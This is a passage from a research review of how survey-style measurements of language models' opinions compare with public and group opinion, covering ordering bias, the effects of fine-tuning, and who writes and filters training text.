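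When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They were also far less varied than people's answers. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

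The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. On average, its answers moved towards that country's, but they could overshoot badly. About 31 percent of both Russians and Americans say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 74 percent when asked to answer as a Russian. It gave "morally acceptable", which 42 percent of Russians chose, a probability of 0.5 percent. Its explanation referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

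Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish had much less effect, and the model's answers remained closest to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans. The model translated the questions itself, and native speakers checked the translations. One question was whether the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. When asked in English how a Turk would answer, the model's answer was yes, which is what 57 percent of Turks say. Its answer to the same question in Turkish defended free speech.

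This is only weak evidence against the mixture formula, under which a question in Turkish should give more weight to Turkish writers. The model had learned mostly from English text, and most of the annotators whose preferences shaped it were North American. Fine-tuning may also have taught it to give the same answers in every language. Only a base model trained on plenty of Turkish text would show whether the formula fails.

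Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF their model received and were surprised to find that it had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. They did not compare the model with its base version. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) made that comparison for other models, using only questions that people in all seven countries considered had answered. After preference fine-tuning, the models' agreement with Americans rose relative to their agreement with Jordanians, Chinese and Nigerians, but hardly changed relative to their agreement with Brazilians, Germans and Australians. The two results would be compatible if most of the change happens early in fine-tuning and further RLHF adds little.

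### Whether the shift recurs in newer models

It does, at least among models whose base versions are public. The companies behind the most capable models do not release base versions, so outside researchers cannot make the comparison for those models.

In the most direct replication, Aldahoul and colleagues gave the policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 election surveys to the base and fine-tuned versions of three open models, asking each to answer as an American voter. They took each model's most common answer to every question and placed each model's set of answers on a left-right scale derived from the human respondents. In 2022 strong Democrats averaged about −3 on this scale and strong Republicans about +4.

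| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Two of the base models scored within about a point of the political centre in both years. The Llama base model did too in 2024, but it scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. All three fine-tuned versions scored near the strong Democrats. These shifts are far larger than anything in OpinionQA, where a few hundredths separated the groups.

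The method accounts for part of the difference. Because the researchers used only the most common answer, a model that supports a policy 51 percent of the time counts the same as one that supports it 99 percent of the time. Less varied answers therefore cannot lower the score by themselves, so the move to the left must come from answers that changed sides. But a base model that splits almost evenly on many questions will be scored on a mix of liberal and conservative answers and appear centrist.

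To check that the base models were not simply choosing by position, the researchers asked every question with the two options in both orders. For the three models in the table, the most common answer was the same in both orders more than 85 percent of the time. The researchers dropped a fourth model, the base version of Mistral Nemo, because it picked whichever option came first on every question.

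Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how much each model mixed liberal and conservative positions. The base models mixed them at least as much as the median voter does, while the fine-tuned models were about as consistent as strong partisans. They conclude that fine-tuning introduces the partisan lean or greatly amplifies it. One of the three models already leaned left on one of the surveys before fine-tuning, so "amplifies" is the safer reading for some of them.

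Other studies found a tilt in the same direction. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Faulborn and colleagues in which base models were often fairly neutral and fine-tuned ones leaned left on both economic and cultural questions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) applied the OpinionQA score to GPT-4.1, a much later OpenAI model than those in the original study. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans, compared with 0.718 and 0.679 for text-davinci-003. After several generations of development, the scores were still low and the tilt was roughly the same.

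The general fall in scores also appears in the economic questions used by Grief-Albert and colleagues. Their published distances can easily be converted to the OpinionQA scale. The averages below cover the general public and six groups.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.77 |

An even spread over the four options would score 0.81. These models replied in their own words, so the fall cannot come from a change in how they handle answer letters. *SimBench* (2025), which compares 45 models on 20 collections of human responses, also reports a trade-off between the usual kinds of fine-tuning and simulating diverse opinions. It found that models do worse when simulating a specific demographic group.

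Grief-Albert and colleagues' results suggest one reason for that difficulty. Their base models made the six groups look too similar, while their fine-tuned models made them look about twice as different as they are. The fine-tuned models were also worse at reproducing which groups are close to each other. In 2023, Anthropic's model had distorted Russ

ian opinion in much the same way.

The poor match with older people partly persists in newer models. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) had five of them estimate what percentage of each group would choose each answer. This tests how well the models predict the groups' answers, not what opinions the models express themselves. Their scores averaged 85.1 out of 100 for people under 30 and 82.7 for people 65 and over. The gap was nearly seven points for OLMo 2 7B, a small model, and less than half a point for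 Claude 3.5.

Findings about which social groups base models resemble have held up least well. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports the errors of four newer base models in predicting each group's answers. All four did better for people with incomes under $30,000 than for people with $100,000 or more, as ada had. Their results for education differed. Llama 2 7B had a smaller error for people who never finished high school (0.191) than for college graduates (0.206), while Llama 3 70B had a larger one (0.180 versus 0.137). If base models simply imitated one shared pool of writers, they should not differ this much in which groups they predict best.

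## Whether base-model survey answers express opinions at all

A program that answered survey questions at random would still resemble some groups of people more than others. In OpinionQA, these would be much the same groups that the base models resembled. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) concluded this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* after testing 43 language models, some base and some fine-tuned, on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly household survey by the US Census Bureau. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

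The survey questions are about facts, such as a person's age, income and health insurance. That makes them a strange test of opinion but a good test of whether a model's answers depend on the question, because the public is much more evenly split on some questions than on others. People split almost evenly on the question about sex, for example, while most answer "no" when asked if they have given birth in the past year. The base models spread their answers about equally widely on both. The spread depended mostly on model size, with larger models giving more even answers whatever the question.

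### The pull of the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected ordering bias, so they printed the answers to each question in every possible order, always labelling them A, B, C and so on from the top. (They used a sample of the orders for the longest questions and for OpenAI's models.) Each answer then sits beside the letter A equally often. A model that responds only to what the answers say should therefore choose A, on average, once in every k times, where k is the number of options. The researchers define *A-bias* as the departure from this:

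A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

Here P(A) is the probability the model gives to A, averaged over the orders. If a model gives A an average probability of 0.70 on a four-option question, its A-bias is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. A model that never chooses A has an A-bias of −0.25.

Every model had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled "A". This bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. It was about as strong in fine-tuned models as in base models.

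A further experiment separated the letter from its position by also assigning the letters at random, so that A might label the last option. The letter usually mattered more than the position, especially in small models. The researchers guessed that this is because many English sentences begin with the word "A". To check, they replaced the label B with I, which begins even more sentences, and the small models then favoured I. Using labels that are about equally common in English, such as R, S and N, didn't solve the problem, because it reduced the letters' effect somewhat but made the models favour particular positions more.

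### What is left after averaging

Averaging each answer's probability over all the orders removes the effect of the letter and leaves any effect of the content. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 90 percent on a yes-or-no question, whatever A stands for. "Yes" then gets 90 percent when it comes first and 10 percent when it comes second, which averages to 50. If the model also leans towards "yes", the two figures might be 95 and 25 percent, which average to 60.

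The base models' averaged answers were close to an even spread on every question, regardless of the model's size. The fine-tuned models' answers were further from an even spread, but mostly not toward the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census of all the models, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

That count depends partly on how one measures nearness. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ m ln(m/p), where m is the model's probability for an answer and p is the share of people who gave it. This penalises a model heavily for putting probability on an answer that hardly anyone gives. Suppose 1 percent of people say yes to a question and a model says yes 20 percent of the time. The model is 19 percentage points from the public and 30 from an even split, but its divergence is 0.43 from the public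 and 0.19 from the even split, so it counts as nearer to the even split. The figure of 6 in 25 may therefore make GPT-4 look worse than it is.

The measure can't explain the whole result, though. The researchers repeated the test on the Pew questions with OpinionQA's own score, leaving out OpenAI's models because of the cost. Every model they tested gave answers closer to an even spread than to those of any of the 60 groups.

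They also had models fill in whole census questionnaires, adding each answer to the prompt for the next question. A classifier could tell the results from real census records more than 90 percent of the time. When they did the same with the 2016 election survey that Argyle and colleagues had used, it was right at least 99 percent of the time. Argyle and colleagues had set GPT-3 the much easier task of supplying one missing answer for a real person. A model can do that well and still invent types of people in the wrong proportions. (The classifier test is severe, however, since one absurd combination, such as a ten-year-old veteran, is enough to give a record away.)

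### How random answers come to look representative

On a question with four ordered options, a divided group might split 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, while a largely united group might split 0.7, 0.2, 0.07 and 0.03. A model with no information about the question gives each option a probability of 0.25.

Turning the model's answers into the divided group's means moving 0.05 of the probability from the second option to the first and another 0.05 from the third to the fourth. Each moves one place, so the distance is 0.10 and the OpinionQA score is 1 − 0.10/3 = 0.967. Matching the united group means moving 0.45 to the first option, with 0.05 coming from one place away, 0.18 from two places and 0.22 from three. The distance is then 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.66 = 1.07, and the score is 0.643. The model appears to represent the divided group almost perfectly, although it holds no view.

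The size of this effect depends on how the ignorant model answers:

| Model's answers | Score, divided group | Score, united group |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the four options | 0.967 | 0.643 |
| Always a single option, picked at random (average score) | 0.567 | 0.545 |
| Always the first option | 0.500 | 0.857 |

The divided group's advantage is 0.324 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the answer options, but shrinks to 0.022 when the model puts all its probability on one arbitrary option.

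Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the more evenly a group's survey answers were spread, the better the models seemed to match it. This held in the Pew polls, the census data and the international surveys behind GlobalOpinionQA. In the Pew polls, the poorest income group, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics had the most even answers in their categories. People aged 65 and over and the widowed, whom Santurkar and colleagues had singled out as poorly represented, had the least even answers in theirs. The whole pattern could therefore appear without any influence from the people who wrote the training text, which undermines the claim that base models mirror poorer, moderate or Christian writers.

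The liberal shift is harder to dismiss as an artefact. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that it too could be one, and part of it probably is. When fine-tuning concentrates a model's answers on one option, groups with divided opinions lose their earlier advantage, and other groups seem to gain on them. This could erase ada's lead of 0.020 for very conservative people over very liberal ones, but it would not by itself produce text-davinci-003's lead of 0.050 for very liberal people. It also doesn't affect Aldahoul and colleagues' later comparison, which used only each model's most common answer.

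### Evidence that the answers have some content

Santurkar and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They repeated their analysis with each question's options in a random order, using the same order for all models, and reported that the ranking of models and the groups they matched stayed largely the same. For a closer look, the figures below give each model's score for Protestants minus its score for atheists in their results.

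| Model | Type | Pew's order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Base | +0.036 | +0.036 |
| davinci | Base | +0.028 | +0.027 |
| text-davinci-001 | Fine-tuned | +0.006 | −0.006 |
| text-davinci-003 | Fine-tuned | −0.019 | −0.030 |
| j1-grande | Base | +0.039 | +0.031 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Fine-tuned | +0.027 | +0.029 |

After the shuffle, OpenAI's fine-tuned models still moved away from Protestants and towards atheists, slightly further than before, so Pew's order did not cause that shift. In the pair from AI21 Labs, the shift fell from 0.012 to 0.002, which suggests that most of it depended on the order.

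Shuffling the answer options once reveals little about whether base models have opinions. It can detect a fixed preference for a position, but it can't distinguish a balanced opinion from no opinion. A model that answered at random would spread its answers evenly in any order, so it would still score highest for Protestants after the shuffle, just as ada did.

The fine-tuned models in the census study give better evidence that answers depend on the content of the questions. The evenness of their averaged answers varied much more from question to question than it did for base models, which could not happen if the questions had no effect. In the largest models, above 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning also seemed to bring the answers closer to the census. On the Pew questions in their original order, three fine-tuned Llama models did not show the usual closer match to groups with evenly spread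 answers.

A base model may also have learned people's viewpoints but be unable to express them through lettered options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models choose A so often because only larger models develop the ability to handle lettered questions. A model that can't handle this format would produce the same near-even averages however varied the views in its training text were.

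When Grief-Albert and colleagues removed the answer options and let base models reply in their own words, the replies did carry information. They compared the models' answers with those of the public and particular groups in 21 cases, and checked whether the models came closer than an even spread across the options. The models did so 20 times on a distance measure that counts near misses for less, but only 11 times on the share of answers that would have to change to match. This suggests the models tended to give answers in the right part of the scale but not in the right percentages.

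The differences between groups are more telling, because the distances between groups in the base models' replies correlated with the real distances at between 0.61 and 0.75. If the models had answered at random, every group would have had the same spread of answers apart from chance, and this correlation would not have appeared. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the base models to estimate the percentages directly, most of the estimates were at least as accurate as assuming an even spread of answers, so the models had learned something about the distribution of opinion before any fine-tuning.

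### When the letter and the sentence disagree

Fine-tuned models tend to begin a reply with "Sure" or an apology, so the probabilities they assign to the option letters A, B, C and D as the first word may be only weakly related to the answer that follows.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether the answer letter a model rates most probable matches the reply it writes. They gave six fine-tuned models 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues in ten orders, recorded the most probable letter, and then let each model write its reply. A classifier that was right in 99 percent of test cases sorted the replies. The letter and the reply disagreed in as many as 66 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, which refused to answer about half the time, and in as few as 13 percent for the largest.

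One instruction from OpinionQA's own prompt checks shows the model an example question that has no real content and whose answer is given as "C". With this instruction, the largest Llama 2 model gave C as its most probable letter about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when it was told to start with a single letter. Its written replies were much more evenly distributed.

In five of the six models, reordering the options also changed the written replies less than the letters. Some of that stability may come from refusals, since a model that declines to discuss a subject can do so whatever order the options are in. But the letters were also less accurate on an exam with correct answers. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 41 percent when Wang and colleagues marked its written replies and 35 percent when they marked its letters. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, again found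 that fine-tuned models' written answers were more robust than their letters, except in one model whose letters and replies agreed.

However, written replies are too unstable to settle what a model's opinion is. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested ten fine-tuned models on the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale. The quiz offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. When the models were not told to pick one, even the most compliant gave a valid answer only 76 percent of the time, and three of the four OpenAI models never did. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63 contained arguments for both sides.

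Most earlier studies dealt with this by instructing the model to choose an answer. Röttger and colleagues tried increasingly forceful instructions, up to telling the model that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if it didn't choose. Some models complied more often, but the GPT-4 models hardly ever did, and the Llama 2 models stopped answering once the prompt mentioned such consequences.

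The researchers then examined two of the models that did comply, GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model. They worded the opening request ten ways, for example using "What is your view" instead of "What is your opinion". Across these versions, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. The overall scores moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same compass. When the researchers asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 usually took the opposite side on 19 statements and Mistral on 23.

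All of those switches were from agreement to disagreement. They seem to reflect a general tendency to agree in multiple-choice answers or to disagree in essays, more than a change of politics. The models did appear more right-wing and libertarian in their essays, but a general tendency to disagree would produce that result if enough of the statements they switched on were left-wing or authoritarian.

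The models' overall direction was steadier than their individual answers. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice request. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Rozado in which models leaned the same way across several political tests. An average over many questions can therefore be fairly reliable even when individual answers are not. This is a difficulty for the diffuse-prior account, which makes its predictions one question at a time.

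### Newer comparisons of ways to ask

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from ten fine-tuned models, using 32 million simulated responses to American and German political surveys. Each prompt described a real participant. The researchers listed the answer options with or without letters and in two orders, then measured how well the answers agreed across these versions. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

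| How the researchers obtained the answer | Models of 1–3 billion parameters | Models of 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first word | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| The same, with only valid options allowed | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Model writes one of the valid options | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Model writes freely, then classifies its own reply | 0.20 | 0.76 |
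| Model writes a percentage for every option | 0.07 | 0.60 |

None of the methods worked well with the smallest models. With the largest, reading the first word's probabilities was the least reliable method, although it is one of the most popular. The percentages that models wrote best matched the spread of answers within social groups, but they are estimates rather than the models' own answers.

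Models' answers can also change when parts of the prompt other than the answer options change. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine fine-tuned models about 24 contested issues, many of them international disputes. They then added arguments for one side or both, reversed the question or translated it. The model's stance stayed the same under all of these changes in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs. Translation changed stances most often, and in disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to favour the country whose language the prompt used. This fits the mixture formula better than the result for Anthropic's 2023 model, whose answers hardly changed with the language.

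The way researchers build a prompt can supply the opinion they then measure. Several recent studies insert a topic into a ready-made sentence such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared such prompts with more natural ones written by a language model, covering three policy issues and three armed conflicts. The two sets gave systematically different estimates of the same model's stance. The difference was clearest when the imagined user was neutral. In those cases, the ready-made sentences exaggerated the model's lean in the direction the inserted text suggested. Human judges found the ready-made prompts less realistic, and language models distinguished them even more sharply. A model might answer differently if its prompt looks like a test, but the paper did not examine this.

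### Asking a base model

Nearly all of these format comparisons concern fine-tuned models, and some of the lessons don't apply to base models. Base models don't tend to refuse or to open with "Sure", but they also aren't trained to follow instructions. The prompt in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* therefore ended with an unfinished sentence, "My response number is", for the base model to complete. Even so, base models gave far more invalid responses than fine-tuned ones, and the largest base model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, gave the most.

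Presenting the question as an interview is not enough either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried eight other prompts, all with lettered options, including an interview and one that named the census. The answers stayed close to an even spread. Grief-Albert and colleagues dropped the options as well, which probably explains much of their better result. But they also used newer models and asked about economic opinions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. In their own tests with letters, the base models still did better than the fine-tuned ones, so answers to lettered questions can still express some opinion.

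For a base model, the most usable answers come from the open interview format of Grief-Albert and colleagues, preferably with several wordings of each question. If a study has to use lettered answer options, it should average the results over every order of the options. In either case, it should report the score that an even spread of answers would get on the same questions, and whether the model's answers change when the question or the speaker changes.

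## Who writes the text that models learn from

Better survey questions help measure a base model's opinions, but testing whether those opinions mirror its corpus also requires knowing what the corpus contains. Several stages of selection determine that. Only some people are online, only some of those write, and some write far more than others. Crawlers collect part of this text, filters keep part of that, and developers give certain sources extra weight.

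The effects of these steps multiply. If two groups are the same size and each of the six steps favours the first by a factor of 1.3, the first group ends up with 1.3⁶ ≈ 4.8 times as much text as the second, or 83 percent of the total, although no single step looks very unfair. Skews at different steps can also cancel out, so a large skew at one step doesn't prove that the finished corpus is skewed.

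### Who is online and who writes

People without internet access write none of this text, and people who write in languages other than English supply little of it. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) cite estimates that English makes up 50 to 60 percent of the web, but about 93 percent of GPT-3's training text and 90 percent of Llama 2's.

Figures on who writes online are mostly old. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) gives some for the sources that developers have valued most. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit's users were men, 59 percent were between 18 and 29, and 43 percent called themselves liberal, while 19 percent called themselves conservative. Racial minorities made up 37 percent of the US population in 2018 but 17 percent of newsroom staff. Few Wikipedia editors are women or live in rural areas.

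Reddit's users, who tend to be young and male, also influence what writing by other people gets into a corpus. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, from the pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. A retired farmer's blog could be included, but only if Reddit users upvoted a post that linked to it.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) classified the authors in a book collection that overlaps heavily with Books3, a set of about 200,000 books that several developers have used to train models. Most of the authors were white and most were Christian. Men outnumbered women, though by less in recent decades.

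Some websites and writers also produce far more text than others. Gururangan and colleagues examined OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's corpus, and found that 1 percent of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75 percent of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied about 1.5 percent each. On Wikipedia, a fairly small number of editors write most of the content. Counting writers would therefore give a very different mix from counting words, as in the invented town's forum.

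### What the crawl collects

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined one such corpus, C4, which Google researchers had made from the archive's April 2019 snapshot. C4 holds 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens.

Dodge and colleagues located the servers for 175,000 randomly chosen pages and found that 51.3 percent of the pages were hosted in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, India hosted 34, the Philippines one, and Pakistan and Nigeria fewer than one each. All four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. But a Nigerian newspaper may well rent space on an American server, so these figures probably exaggerate the American share.

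Spelling also gives evidence of where writers come from, and it doesn't depend on where a page's server is. Nayeem and Rafiei compared American and British spellings, such as "catalog" and "catalogue", in six training corpora. The American spelling made up about 75 percent of uses in C4, averaged over the word pairs, and between 73 and 87 percent in the other five corpora. These shares are consistent with heavily American text, although many people outside the United States also use American spelling.

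Some of the text has no individual author in any useful sense. The website that supplied the most text to C4 was Google's patent archive. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, and Google translates such patents by machine. Governments also write some of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two current open corpora that together cover well over a thousand languages. A state news agency can publish thousands of articles expressing views that few of its country's citizens hold.

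### Filters for offensive words

C4's developers deleted every document that contained a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. This removed 8 percent of the remaining documents but 21 percent of the remaining text, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues compared the versions of C4 before and after blocklist filtering. They couldn't identify who wrote each document, so they used a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles the English of different ethnic groups. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the documents classified as African American English and 32 percent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those classified as White-aligned English.

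In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups concerned medicine, law and politics. The researchers also read a small sample of deleted documents that mentioned lesbian or gay people. In that sample, 22 percent of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage. A word filter can therefore change the text available on a question that pollsters ask, such as same-sex marriage, even if nobody meant to favor a side.

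African American Language was already scarce in C4 before the blocklist was applied, so the blocklist is not the main reason for its scarcity. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same classifier over 12 open corpora. It labelled 0.11 percent of C4's documents as African American Language before the blocklist and 0.07 percent after it. Across the corpora, the share ranged from 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb restricted to educational text, to 0.18 percent in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2.

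All of these shares are uncertain. Three native speakers checked 1,054 of the C4 texts the classifier had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

### Filters for quality

Filters that select good writing usually remove much more text than filters that screen out harmful text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared several methods and found that classifiers for harmful text removed less than 1 percent of sentences, while methods that compare documents with approved text removed between 11 and 45 percent of the content.

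Gururangan and colleagues used OpenAI's published description to rebuild the quality filter for GPT-3's training data. The filter is a simple classifier trained to distinguish approved text (Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit) from random web pages. A document's score is the estimated probability that it belongs with the approved text. They scored 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, then compared the average scores of 968 schools with official data on the schools and their surroundings.

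| Difference between schools | Change in score (out of 100) | Change when the local vote is included |
|---|---|---|
| County 10 points more rural | −0.7 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| 10 points more adults with a degree | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Public school, not private | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| County 10 points more Republican in 2016 | not included | −1.1 |

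The filter slightly favours writing by students in richer, better-educated and more urban places. All the factors together explain about 15 percent of the variation between schools. Gururangan and colleagues left the Republican vote out of their main analysis because it is closely correlated with rurality and they thought wealth and geography were more likely causes. A county's vote is also weak evidence of the opinions of the teenager who wrote the article.

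An article's subject affected its score far more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The filter scored professional news articles from unreliable outlets about the same as those from reliable ones. It would therefore increase the share of formal political writing in a corpus, whatever its political leaning or accuracy.

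In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with a page describing their creator. From these pages they extracted the creator's interests, location and, for individuals, occupation or other role. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. The researchers then ran ten filters from earlier language-model projects on another page from each site.

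In one test, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring 10 percent of pages. In another, they removed only the lowest-scoring 10 percent. If a filter were unrelated to a creator's role, each figure below would be about 10 percent.

| What the filter treats as good text | Role kept most often | Role removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Pages linked on Reddit | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
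| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia articles | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |

The most favoured roles depend on which text the developers approved, and they mostly follow the subjects of the pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score a little lower. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even on the same topic. One set of simple rules about length, repetition and common words removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. (It removed only 16 percent of the pages by people who called themselves atheists.)

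Location mattered most for the filters that identify English. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, although the study included only sites that another detector had already classified as English. Some of the Asian pages combined English with another language, and others contained product or place names that the software misclassified as foreign text. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product, so the filters don't simply favour rich countries.

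The researchers tested each filter separately, whereas developers apply several in sequence. The extreme cut-offs also exaggerate what happens in practice, since many projects keep more than a tenth of their pages.

### Newer quality filters

Several developers have since replaced Wikipedia and news as their standard of good text. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model from Meta graded sample pages for educational value, and the developers trained a classifier on the grades. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that the classifier for DCLM, another widely used corpus, was trained on instructions and answers written by language models and on the most popular answers in a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

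These filters probably favour newspaper correspondents less than GPT-3's did. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu consists mainly of educational material and that DCLM is more varied and conversational. But there seems to be no study of either classifier like the one on school newspapers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, still relies on Gururangan and Lucy to describe whom quality filters exclude.

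Deas and colleagues tested 16 recent filters for language, toxicity or quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove text classified as African American Language than text classified as White Mainstream English. The test used only texts to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, a range in which their annotators had found few real examples of African American Language. Some of the filters may have been rejecting lists of rappers' names rather than real dialect. Among texts from known sources, most filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are available online.

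Developers might also start filtering less. In small experiments, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl outperformed models trained on filtered versions when the models were large enough and trained for long enough. If this also holds for much larger models, future training text may resemble the raw crawl more closely and contain more of its spam.

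### Which text counts more than once

Developers also decide how often a model trains on each source. Dodge and colleagues give the mix for GPT-3, in rounded figures, as 60 percent filtered web pages, 22 percent pages popular on Reddit, 16 percent books and 3 percent Wikipedia. The filtered web pages came to about 400 billion tokens. English Wikipedia had 4.3 billion in 2024, by Nayeem and Rafiei's count, and was probably smaller when OpenAI collected it. On these figures, GPT-3 trained on a sentence from Wikipedia at least four or five times as often as on one from the filtered web pages. The developers of SmolLM2 drew 60 percent of their English web text from FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent from DCLM, because that ratio gave good results on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

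Repetition can also be accidental. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot but not between snapshots. A page that stayed online for years could therefore appear in the corpus many more times than one its author soon deleted.

### Why most authors remain unknown

Web pages rarely state the author's age, race, income or politics, and Common Crawl doesn't record them. Dodge and colleagues consider identifying each document's author infeasible and ethically questionable. Lucy and colleagues chose not to extract race or gender from the self-descriptions they studied, because few people state them and guesses would often be wrong. Even location is usually missing, because developers mostly organise large corpora by detected language, not by region (*FineWeb-CLaR*, 2026). Outsiders can't examine the training corpora of many commercial models at all.

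Researchers therefore use proxies such as server location, dialect or a school's postcode, but these can be very inaccurate for individual authors. Deas and colleagues' annotators thought that 51 percent of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to be by native speakers. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a human, and some of the rest were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. About 12 percent of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American Language shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics.

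### From authors to opinions

Knowing who wrote every document in a corpus would still not be enough to tell which opinions the documents express. Members of any group disagree with one another, and the members who write may hold different views from those who don't.

The size of the error depends on how much the groups disagree. Suppose 50 percent of men and 56 percent of women support a policy, and everyone writes what they think. A corpus with equal amounts of text by men and women would be 53 percent in favour. If men wrote 71 percent of the text, it would be 51.7 percent in favour, a difference of only 1.3 points.

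Political composition has a much larger effect. Suppose 80 percent of liberals and 20 percent of conservatives support the policy, and liberals and conservatives write in the 43-to-19 ratio found among Reddit's users. Support in the text would then be 62 percent, compared with 50 percent if the two groups wrote equal amounts. But web pages seldom record their authors' ideology.

The evidence on authorship supports some rough predictions about base models. They should know more about American politics than Nigerian politics, draw more often on arguments that appear in news articles and reference works, and favour American usage. Nayeem and Rafiei found that models favoured American usage when asked simply for English, and that asking for British English reduced this preference but did not always remove it. Some of the preference may come from fine-tuning, because American forms were also more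 common in all 21 fine-tuning datasets they examined.

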